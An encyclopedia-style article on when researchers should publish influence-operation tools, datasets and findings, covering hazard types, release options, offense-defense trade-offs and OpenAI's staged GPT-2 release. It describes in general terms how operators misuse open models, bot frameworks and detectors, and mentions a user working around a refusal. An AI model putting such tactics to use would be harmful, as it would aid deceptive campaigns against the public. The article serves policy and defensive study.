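# Release norms for influence operation tools, datasets and findings

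## What influence operation tooling is and how it can be released

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it or how many they are. Governments, political groups and hired firms now run these operations mostly on social media, where a small staff can pose as hundreds of unconnected citizens. University researchers, technology companies and security firms that study these campaigns end up with things an operator would also want, such as models that write propaganda, software that runs fake accounts and archives of old campaigns. These are loosely called influence operation tooling. Release norms are the habits and rules its holders use to decide what to publish, to whom and in how much detail.

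Few of the rules for releasing influence operation tools are formal. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found no overarching standard for releasing AI systems responsibly and no body that could set one, which left the decision largely to the organisations that built them. Propaganda researchers are in much the same position, but their decision is harder because other researchers often need the dangerous material itself to check a result or build a defence.

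### Influence operations, open persuasion and disinformation

Definitions of influence operations vary in breadth. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl et al., 2023) includes any organised attempt to affect an audience towards some aim. It treats an operation as acceptable only if the audience can see where it comes from, its content is accurate, and it does not call for anything violent or hateful. Companies that look for operations on their own services instead include concealment in the definition. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. Under its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, Meta removes networks in which false identities are central, whatever their content or ideology.

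Concealment separates an influence operation from open persuasion. Coordination alone does not, because political parties regularly ask real supporters to post the same message. Shannon McGregor, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, calls this routine campaign practice in a remark published in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. Some cases fall in between, such as a citizen who is paid to promote a cause and posts under a real name without mentioning the money. This person hides who is behind the message and fails the transparency test of Yadav and colleagues, but would probably pass Meta's test, which is based on false identities.

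Disinformation is a different thing again, because the word describes content. The narrow definition in the Council of Europe's *Resisting Disinformation* (2026) covers false or misleading information that someone spreads deliberately, to cause harm or to gain by deceiving the public. A minister who lies on television under his own name spreads disinformation without running an influence operation. The reverse also happens. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, likely in China, who had ChatGPT write short comments blaming data centres for rising household electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted the comments on X beside links to legitimate news stories about power prices. Many real Americans hold that opinion, and the deception lay in who was speaking. Hardly anyone engaged with the posts. (The Council of Europe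 itself goes on to use "disinformation" in a broad sense that includes information operations, so the two words often blur in policy documents.)

### What research on operations produces

An artefact, in this context, is anything a study produces that somebody else could reuse.

Model weights are the trained numerical parameters of an AI system, and anyone who has the file can run the system. An operator can run it on private machines, remove its safeguards and generate articles without a company monitoring its use, while a defender can use the same file to learn what its output looks like and train detectors on it. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security firm Recorded Future, describes CopyCop, a Russian network that had set up at least 200 new fake websites that year. The network likely wrote its articles with two uncensored versions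 of Llama 3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Recorded Future (2024) itself relied heavily on generative AI to sort through the network's output.

A bot framework is software that runs many automated accounts, each with its own persona. Operators can use it instead of building their own, and defenders can use it to stage a mock campaign on a closed test network and see which accounts their detectors miss. There is demand for such software. The operators behind the data centre comments also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

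Prompts are the written instructions given to a model. An operator can paste a published prompt into another model and get a similar persona or slanted article. A company can use the same prompt to check whether its own model refuses it.

Synthetic text is the sample propaganda that a study generates. An operator could post or imitate it, and a defender can use it as labelled examples for a detector. It is probably the least useful of these artefacts to an attacker, since anyone with a chatbot can make more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and that the popularity of the posting accounts seemed to explain more of the difference than the text did. This suggests that software for building and maintaining credible accounts would help an operator more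 than additional text would.

Records of real accounts are the posts and profiles of people and bots that took part in past campaigns. Defenders need them, along with records of ordinary accounts for comparison, to train and test detectors. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) released both in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*: posts from 26 campaigns that a platform had attributed to 16 state actors, and over 13 million posts by 303,000 other accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates. An operator could study the files to learn what the detected accounts had in common. The release could also expose the ordinary users. The researchers pseudonymised the data by replacing usernames, account numbers and links with codes from a one-way function, and they deleted locations. But they kept the wording of the posts, so someone may be able to find a post's author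 by searching for a distinctive sentence.

Tactic descriptions explain how operations work, from registering websites to recruiting influencers. Operators can use them as a manual, and defenders can use them to recognise the next campaign and plan a countermeasure for each of its stages, which security people call breaking the kill chain. The EEAS (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, used STIX to record the 540 incidents it detected in 2025. STIX is a data format from cyber security that splits an incident into standard parts so that different teams can compare their records.

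The last kind of artefact is the headline finding, a single sentence such as "the bots persuaded people better than humans did". It does not describe the method, but an operator can still learn from it that a method is worth paying for, and a platform's safety team can use it to help win a budget.

### Three hazards

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts the dangers of publishing into three types, loosely following a taxonomy by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The types differ mainly in how capable someone has to be to misuse what is published.

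A product hazard is software that people can use for harm as it stands. It mostly helps those with little skill or only a passing motive. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of ready-made software for hacking into computers. Face-generating websites, which they discuss separately as an example of falling technical barriers, play a similar role in influence operations. High-quality synthetic faces had been possible for well over a year before websites offered one to any visitor at a click. Until then, operators had often put stolen photographs on their fake accounts. An investigator could trace those with a reverse image search, but a newly generated face has no original to find.

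A data hazard is detailed information or output that becomes harmful once it spreads, including model weights, training data and code. Using it takes some technical ability, but not a research team. CopyCop's use of Llama 3 is an example, since it required obtaining uncensored versions, hosting them and connecting them to a publishing system. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the infrastructure.

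An attention hazard is research that points people towards an idea they might not otherwise have had. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in her foreword to the EEAS report that operators now "groom" chatbots by flooding the internet with false information in the hope that the models will repeat it. Suppose a laboratory showed that this was cheap and reliable, and newspapers reported it. Operators who had never considered the technique would learn that it works, even if the laboratory released no code or list of sites. They could also use the finding to persuade a sceptical boss, which Ovadya and Whittlestone treat as a factor in whether a new technique catches on.

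Reducing one hazard can increase another. Keeping quiet about the idea behind a tool, especially around journalists, limits the attention hazard. But a platform may not spend money on detecting a new kind of bot until there is some public concern about it, and detection is one of the main protections once the code is out. Silence can therefore leave the tool more dangerous. Conversely, a group that withholds its code and loudly announces that it has done so addresses the data hazard but adds to the attention hazard.

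How much this matters depends on how far a technique has already spread. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a path from awareness, through deployment, to sustained use. At the deployment stage they ask, among other things, whether the new capability fits into work the attacker already does. Generated faces did, because operators were already making fake profiles. For use to be sustained, the attacker has to think the returns justify the expense and effort, and easy detection can persuade them to stop. Movement along the path is hard to reverse, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the access ratchet. It means that "nobody has misused this yet" is weak evidence of safety, since a single convenient website might be enough to bring the technique into wide use. It also makes release decisions lopsided, because a researcher can publish withheld work later but cannot undo publication.

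### The range of release choices

Solaiman arranges AI releases along a gradient of six levels, which are fully closed, staged, hosted, API access, downloadable, and fully open. A fully open release must include every component, including training data, so a model with only its weights public counts as downloadable. Developers can also gate hosted, API or downloadable releases by checking who gets access.

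The gradient describes generative AI systems. Researchers on influence operations also hold account archives and lists of tactics, and they use two further arrangements that do not appear on it, release on request and sharing with defenders only. The full range, from most to least open, looks roughly like this:

| Choice | What outsiders get | What control the holder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Anyone can take everything | None |
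| Staged release | Weaker versions first, stronger ones later | Can stop before the next stage |
| Gated access | A copy, for applicants who pass a check or sign terms | Chooses recipients, cannot watch the copies |
| On request | A copy, for people who write in and convince the holder | The same, with a fresh judgement each time |
| Hosted access | Use of a system that stays on the holder's servers | Can log use, limit it and cut people off |
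| Defenders only | Platforms, security teams or officials get the material | Chooses recipients; the public cannot check the work |
| Withheld | Nothing, or a paper without the artefact | Complete, barring a leak |

The order is approximate, and a gated download can be riskier than an open demonstration on a well-run server. Some of the controls are also weaker than they look. Solaiman notes that researchers share files within their own circles, so gating downloads slows their spread but doesn't stop it. Stability AI, which makes image generators, began with hosted access to its Stable Diffusion model in 2022 and planned to release the weights afterwards, but somebody leaked them 12 days later. Release on request depends on the judgement of whoever reads the email, and Ovadya and Whittlestone say this vetting often amounts to error-prone googling of the applicant. Sharing with defenders is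 more orderly where channels already exist. Meta, for example, says on its *Security threats* page that it shares its findings with industry peers and security researchers.

Hosting gives the most practical control. OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the data centre comments because ChatGPT runs on its own servers, but nobody can ban CopyCop from using its private copies of Llama. Hosting controls only the one service, though. ChatGPT refused when an individual linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The effect of a release or a refusal is therefore its marginal uplift, the difference it makes to what an attacker could already do by other means.

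A model that anyone can download may still be hard to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compares what it takes to run different models with downloadable weights. The largest Llama 3.1 needed at least eight specialist processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, while small models derived from the Chinese firm DeepSeek's could run on a personal computer. CopyCop's models were of that small size, with 8 billion parameters, so price was unlikely to stop a network with state backing. The paper also notes that an easy-to-use interface makes a model accessible to malicious users with little technical skill. In terms of the three hazards, somebody who adds a simple chat window to downloadable weights turns a data hazard into a product hazard without releasing any new research.

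Release options depend on the artefact. Hosting is easy for a model but doesn't work for an idea, because readers who have seen a list of tactics will still know them. For descriptions and findings, the main decision is how much detail to publish. Researchers can choose the timing for any artefact. Ovadya and Whittlestone list several options: releasing on a fixed date that leaves time to prepare defences, reviewing the decision every couple of months, or waiting for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique.

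### Coordinated disclosure

Many arguments about release borrow from coordinated disclosure in computer security. Under this practice, a person who finds a software flaw tells the maintainers privately and withholds the details from the public until they have had a chance to fix it. If the flaw affects many companies, a coordinating body, such as a computer emergency response team, can warn them. The finder then publishes, so others can check the work and look for similar flaws elsewhere. Finders often set the publication date in advance so that maintainers can't delay indefinitely. This works because a specific party can fix the flaw, and because the published details do much less damage once users have installed the fix. Influence operations have no obvious equivalent of that fix. Coordinated disclosure also requires the finder to be ahead of the attackers, and that lead is getting shorter.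 In 2026 Lawfare reported the view of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI is shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

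## The case for publishing and the case for withholding

Influence operation tools are useful to both operators and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which group gains more when researchers publish this kind of work. They wrote after a 2019 dispute over whether to publish AI text generators, in which both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. Publication often helps defenders in that field, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same was true of AI.

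Their framework covers only misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, so work could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

### Who gains from a released bot framework

Suppose a university group has built a bot framework to run mock campaigns on a closed test network and must decide whether to publish the code.

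Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, their term for whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, either by working it out or by getting it from each other. Simple bots are already easy to get. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, working for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, bought fake engagement for their own non-political posts on seven platforms. For €252 they got 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, delivered by about 30,000 accounts. Buyers of such packages need no software. But these accounts mainly worked by volume, and most of the other material they promoted was cryptocurrency scams and advertising. Cyabra, a company that contributed to the study, described a newer kind of account that uses AI-written text to blend into real conversations. Publishing a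 framework for such accounts would help operators more than publishing another program for mass-producing likes.

Attackers also need the ability to use what they get, which Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption and application capacity. A military intelligence agency could write its own bot framework, and somebody who has never run a program could not get a published one to work. Publication would mainly help those in between, such as a small political consultancy with one competent programmer. This range of skill, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", depends on what the group publishes. An insight is most useful to people who were close to finding it themselves, code to the less skilled, and model weights to those who cannot afford to train a model. Defensive results can also help attackers, because an operator can use a report on which of the group's bots the detectors missed,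 and why, to design better bots.

The same two factors apply to defenders. Large platforms already know about bots and employ specialists to find them, so they would learn little from the code. Small platforms and university teams have more to gain. In the Riga experiment, Bluesky, a small network, removed 55% of the fake accounts, but all of the fake engagement was still online after four weeks.

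Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication. For a bot framework, the additional research might be the main benefit of publication, because university researchers without access to a platform's internal data could all test their detectors against the same tool.

The next factor is whether an effective solution exists. Platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the identified fake accounts in the 2025 round of the Riga experiment, up from about 13% in 2024. This is evidence that detection can improve, but not that releasing tools improves it, because the study does not link the change to the publication of any tool.

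The last factor is how hard it is to distribute the fix. A platform can switch on a better detector for all its users at once, which is probably the best argument for publishing a bot framework. But each platform has to do this separately. TikTok removed the fake activity on the sample of posts the Riga team sent it, but left it on the rest.

Shevlane and Dafoe weigh these factors for AI research in general and tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. For the bot framework, the answer seems to depend on how much it adds to what operators can already rent and whether platforms would learn anything from it.

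### Why a public cannot be patched

Coordinated disclosure relies on software patches, which programmers can often write in a few weeks and distribute through automatic updates. Other fields lack such a convenient remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-keyed locks, building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

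Influence operations are more like the locks. They exploit ordinary social habits, such as finding an opinion more credible when many apparently unconnected people hold it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a fraud in which criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. Recognising people by their voices and paying attention to what others think are both too useful to give up.

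Publishing a tool could still serve as a warning. But constant suspicion is tiring and can lead people to distrust true information too. The evidence that training helps is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists media literacy programmes among the ways a society can prepare for AI-generated content, but finds little concrete evidence that most such measures work against AI harms.

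A platform's detector is the closest thing to a patch, since it protects people without changing their habits, but it is weaker than a software patch because it misses some fake accounts and flags some real ones. Operators can also test their output against a detector and post only what gets through, which is one reason Shevlane and Dafoe give for not making detectors freely available. Some researchers claim that a generator is the best detector of its own output, which would favour releasing the generator, but even a very good detector has to keep up with operators who change their methods.

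Publishing is also becoming riskier on the software side of the comparison. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that tracks downloadable AI systems, lists an October 2026 report that the model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the developers had delivered the fixes to users.

### A worked example

Arithmetic makes the trade-off easier to see. All the numbers in this example are invented.

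Suppose operators post 2,000,000 fake comments a month and platforms remove 60% of them. A research group then releases a bot framework, and new operators use it to post another 200,000. Platforms also study the framework, and their removal rate rises.

| Invented scenario | Comments posted | Removal rate | Comments remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 2,000,000 | 60% | 800,000 |
| Release, no better detection | 2,200,000 | 60% | 880,000 |
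| Release, slightly better detection | 2,200,000 | 63% | 814,000 |
| Release, break-even | 2,200,000 | about 63.6% | 800,000 |
| Release, much better detection | 2,200,000 | 66% | 748,000 |

The release reduces the number of comments left up only if it raises the removal rate by more than about 3.6 percentage points. If platforms remove a share r of N comments and the release adds A more, the removal rate has to rise by more than (1 − r) × A / (N + A). Here that is 0.4 × 200,000 / 2,200,000, or 0.036. If the release adds twice as many comments, the removal rate has to exceed about 66.7%, so the 66% in the table is no longer enough.

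The table is also based on the assumption that better detection applies to every fake comment. If platforms instead learn to recognise only the released framework, catching 90% of its comments and still 60% of all others, 820,000 remain, which is more than before the release. Even if they catch all of the framework's comments, 800,000 remain, the same as before. The release can therefore reduce the total only if studying this framework helps platforms find bots that run on other software. This is the main thing the research group needs to establish, and it could test it before publishing by training a detector on its own bots and trying it on accounts from past campaigns.

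Operators can use the code on the day it comes out, while platforms need time to respond. If detection stays at 60% for three months, 240,000 additional comments get through. Once detection reaches 66%, 52,000 fewer comments get through each month than without the release, so it takes almost five more months to offset the additional 240,000.

Nobody has measured the total number of fake comments, the number that a released tool adds, or how much a release improves detection. The starting removal rate is also unknown, because platforms can't count the fakes they miss. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues come closest to measuring it, because they bought the fake engagement and so knew how much there was. But they studied commercial, non-political engagement, and their 50.4% removal rate averages very different platforms, from 96% of accounts on the Russian network VKontakte to 4% on TikTok. It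 also counts accounts, not what the accounts posted. About 70% of the fake engagement was still on VKontakte after four weeks, even though the platform had removed nearly all the fake accounts. About 43% remained on X and 79% on Facebook. Anyone who puts a real removal rate into this calculation would first have to decide whether to count accounts or engagement.

### Objections to withholding

People who favour publication often say that withholding is pointless because somebody else will build the same thing. Two master's students made this point by rebuilding GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially held back in 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. A state agency may be able to reproduce a model, but plenty of other people cannot, and some who could rebuild it from a paper would never have had the idea.

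They also argue that researchers should ignore the prospect of someone else publishing and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups each publish because the other nine probably will, the tool comes out ten times and each group can say that its own decision made no difference. But if only one group follows this advice, it gives up its publication and prevents nothing. The rule makes most sense where few groups can build the artefact and they are in touch with each other. That may be true of the largest AI models, but it is not true of bot frameworks, which a competent programmer can write.

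Ovadya and Whittlestone also point out that two harmless pieces of research can become dangerous together. For example, a paper on giving chatbots consistent personalities and another on scheduling posts both look innocent, but together they cover a good part of a bot framework. Shevlane and Dafoe propose judging a line of research by the methods it is likely to lead to, instead of judging each paper alone. This is good advice but hard to follow, since consistent personalities are also useful in games and customer service, and a strict reviewer could end up blocking a great deal of ordinary work. That objection to strict review is weaker against withholding a finished system, because putting the pieces together and making them work takes effort that publishing the system would save attackers.

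Restraint also lets what Ovadya and Whittlestone call defectors, researchers who ignore an agreement, gain a competitive edge by publishing. A single defector is enough to make a tool available to everyone. Ovadya and Whittlestone reply that careful release can still reduce harm if it slows the spread of a technique, particularly if defenders use the time. In the invented example, if a defector publishes an equivalent framework a year later, the delay has kept 80,000 comments a month, or 960,000 in total, from getting through, even if the platforms did nothing to prepare.

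The harm that withholding does to open science is harder to answer, because it is certain while the misuse is only possible. If a study reports that its bots changed people's minds, other researchers need the bots' messages to check the claim, and may need the model as well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that access through a company's servers is often not enough, because companies regularly retire their hosted models, which makes old experiments impossible to repeat. Companies' safety filters also hinder some legitimate work, such as simulations of human behaviour that have to include abusive speech. The same filters would hinder a mock propaganda campaign. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that restricted release concentrates power in a few research groups and can frighten the public by making a technique seem more dangerous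 than it is.

The usual reply is that researchers can share material without publishing it to everyone. A group could give its bots' messages to reviewers and to other teams that want to repeat the study. Ovadya and Whittlestone would like outside bodies to do the vetting, and they think better procedures could make available work that organisations now withhold on their own initiative. Without such bodies, researchers the holder has never heard of are the most likely to miss out, and they may be the ones with no other way of getting the material.

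### Objections to publishing

One objection to publishing is the product hazard, the risk that easy-to-use tools will reach unskilled people who would not otherwise have tried to run influence operations. Researchers can respond by leaving out the parts that make a tool convenient. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention groups that released their code but deliberately made it hard for non-experts to use. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this also makes the code less useful to unskilled defenders. Other people also often build easier versions later.

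Another argument for publishing work on influence operations is that unskilled people can already rent bots cheaply. This argument holds for bought likes and generic comments, but it is much weaker for accounts that can hold a conversation, which a casual buyer is less likely to get in a standard package.

The other main objection to release is that nobody can undo it. Sites that host code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can delete their copies, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* this is a significant barrier to casual misuse. Determined users can still find copies elsewhere.

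Supporters of publication can answer that waiting does irreversible harm too, because nobody can rerun an election that an undetected operation affected. They can also say that some artefacts lose their value. An old copy of a bot framework tends to stop working when the platforms' websites change, unless someone maintains it. Model weights and descriptions of tactics do not lose their value in this way. The objection that publication is irreversible therefore seems strongest for weights and tactics, and weaker for account software that its authors do not intend to maintain.

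### Open-weight models and marginal uplift

How much a release helps attackers depends on what they can already download, and by late 2026 that includes models close to the best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag behind the frontier could be longer.

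Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of about four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. This suggests that scores on public tests overstate open models' abilities. None of these measures covers skill at propaganda, so they are only a rough guide to what an operator gains.

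For short political comments the gap hardly matters, because models were good enough years ago. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) calculates when a language model saves a propagandist money. Using reported wages and quotas at Russian operations, Musser estimated that a post written by a person cost about $0.44 on average. A person who uses a model has to check its output and discard some of it, so the model saves money roughly when the usable share of its output exceeds the time it takes to check a post divided by the time it takes to write one. Someone who checks four times as fast as they write therefore needs more than one post in four to be usable. Musser found that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%, and that monitoring a hosted model does little to raise propagandists' costs when they can switch to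 an open one.

A research group that releases another text generator in 2026 therefore gives operators very little, and withholding it protects hardly anyone. Keeping a more advanced capability on a monitored server may still delay misuse, but by months, not years, if open models keep improving at their current pace.

Bot frameworks are different because they can become more useful as open models improve. Musser covers only the cost of writing, and warns that maintaining fake accounts may cost more for some operations. Better models do not remove that cost by themselves, but an operator can replace the model inside a framework with a newer one. A framework that produced clumsy conversations at publication might produce convincing ones a year later without any change to its code, which an assessment made on the day of release would miss.

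Few studies have measured marginal uplift properly, even for AI models. Kapoor and colleagues propose that analysts name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the open model adds, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the remaining uncertainties. They assessed seven misuse studies this way and found six incomplete. They judged that Musser's, their disinformation example, lacked an account of existing defences and evidence of the added risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare new models with what is already available.

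Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it compared them with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 on biology and hacking, but not on propaganda. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the models added to existing risks, because it could do little about misuse once the weights were out.

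One weakness of such comparisons is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up even when each one looks acceptable. In another invented example, if ten releases in a row each raised the number of surviving fake comments by 2%, the total would rise by about 22%, though no single developer would have found anything alarming. Asking Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field would reveal this increase, but comparing each release with last month's models would not.

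## GPT-2: a language model released in stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version. The company, then a non-profit, had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam. The company therefore published a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the training code.

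OpenAI called this release an experiment in responsible disclosure, an older name for coordinated disclosure, though there was no fix to wait for. It knew some laboratories could build their own copy, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what such systems might do.

It is unclear whether GPT-2 was good enough to worry about. OpenAI reported that about half of the model's samples were reasonable when the subject was common in the training data, as Brexit was. By Musser's break-even rule, that would save money for an operator who could check a post in less than half the time it took to write one. But a reasonable sample is not always usable as propaganda, and GPT-2 sometimes made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

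### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each model and setting |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2 text and an updated report |

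(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older articles use those figures.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the company released the smallest model first because larger models write coherent text more reliably. OpenAI then used what it learned from each release to decide about the next. Before the May release, it considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish something similar, and whether anyone had misused the smaller model. It also judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, an early form of the marginal uplift argument.

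In August OpenAI planned to publish the largest model within a few months, unless misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings persuaded it not to. It did not specify how much misuse or what findings would be enough.

Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar staged releases, the latter for a fake-news generator called Grover. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. These conversations were awkward because they required talking candidly about unreleased systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach. NVIDIA trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters that summer. By November other organisations had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly to give the field an example of a completed staged release.

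### Partners, forums and three tiers of attacker

Between releases, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the unreleased models under a legal agreement that allowed only non-commercial use. It published the agreement so that other laboratories could use it for similar arrangements. A group at Cornell University studied how readers respond to generated disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists could use the model. Researchers at the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and a team at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone has retrained the model on a specialised subject.

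OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* sorts potential attackers into three tiers. People in the lowest tier have little skill or money and may act out of ideology or curiosity. People in the middle tier can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, many of them working for states.

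Actors in the lower two tiers are easier to observe because they often organise in public. OpenAI monitored online forums where people coordinate disinformation and abuse, and found discussion of misuse but minimal evidence of attempts. It saw no clear sharing of malicious code, and only a handful of people described explicit plans. Those who talked about misusing GPT-2 tended to know little about machine learning. Moderately skilled programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord. Malicious groups could have adapted these bots, but OpenAI expected that to be slow.

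This monitoring could not reveal much about the top tier, whose members do not plan operations on open forums. OpenAI acknowledged this, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The gap is serious for influence operations because states run many of the largest ones. A forum search also could not show whether someone was already posting GPT-2 text under false names. The finding is decent evidence that amateurs did not rush to use the model, but weak evidence about professionals.

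### How convincing the text was

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group of readers, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and chosen which ones to show, as a propagandist probably would, so the 72% is a result for GPT-2 with a human editor. It measures belief in an article, not a change of political opinion. OpenAI said in August that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

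A later Cornell survey compared three of the sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. This time OpenAI drew the opposite lesson, that releasing the largest model seemed to add little risk, because it scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million model.

That comparison depends heavily on the starting point. The 774-million-parameter model was the relevant baseline in November because OpenAI had itself published it in August. But the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May, more than four times its gain over the August model. Judging each release only against the one before can hide the total increase. OpenAI could fairly answer that other groups were catching up anyway, but the credibility scores alone are not enough to show that.

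The Middlebury team tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a small collection of texts so that it picks up their style and content. They made versions for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism, and each could generate propaganda for its ideology. The work shows that adaptation was feasible for a research group. It does not show whether a real extremist group would have found it worth the effort, and the forum monitoring suggests that few were trying.

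### How detectable the text was

Releasing GPT-2 would matter much less if platforms could reliably recognise its text. OpenAI began with a simple classifier that compared how often words and pairs of words occurred in human and generated text. Guessing would be right half the time. On text generated without restrictions, the classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Many users limit the model to its 40 most likely choices for each next word, which makes the text more coherent but also more predictable. On such text, accuracy ranged from 97% for the smallest model to 93% for the largest.

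For the November release, OpenAI fine-tuned another language model to make a stronger detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's output. The company still considered it not accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

A hypothetical example shows why the bar is so high. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 comments, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written comments but also flags 49,500 by people, so roughly five flags in six are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 machine-written comments and wrongly flags 990 by people.

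A weak detector can still help judge a whole account. The Middlebury researchers found that detection tools caught few of their synthetic texts, but could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a generator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool flags 20% of generated posts and 1% of human ones. Over 50 posts, a fully generated account would get about ten flags, while a human author would usually get one or none.

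OpenAI published its detector knowing that operators could use it to find out which texts would evade it. It also published the full model, partly to help others study detection. Both decisions favoured outside researchers over secrecy, and by November little was still secret.

### Complaints about hype and reproducibility

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction to the February decision as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. OpenAI had briefed journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The Next Web quoted the researcher Matt Gardner complaining that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that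 every new human can spread fake news too, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-2 was dangerous and was more concerned about where text generators were heading, but news outlets ran headlines calling the model too dangerous to release. The Next Web blamed the company for putting a research result and an argument about publication ethics into the same email to reporters. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

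OpenAI's monitoring partly supports these critics. The company thought media coverage had prompted the forum discussion of misuse, which had died down by the May release. The announcement was meant to reduce risk but created an attention hazard. It seems to have done little damage, mainly because the people it attracted did not know how to use the model.

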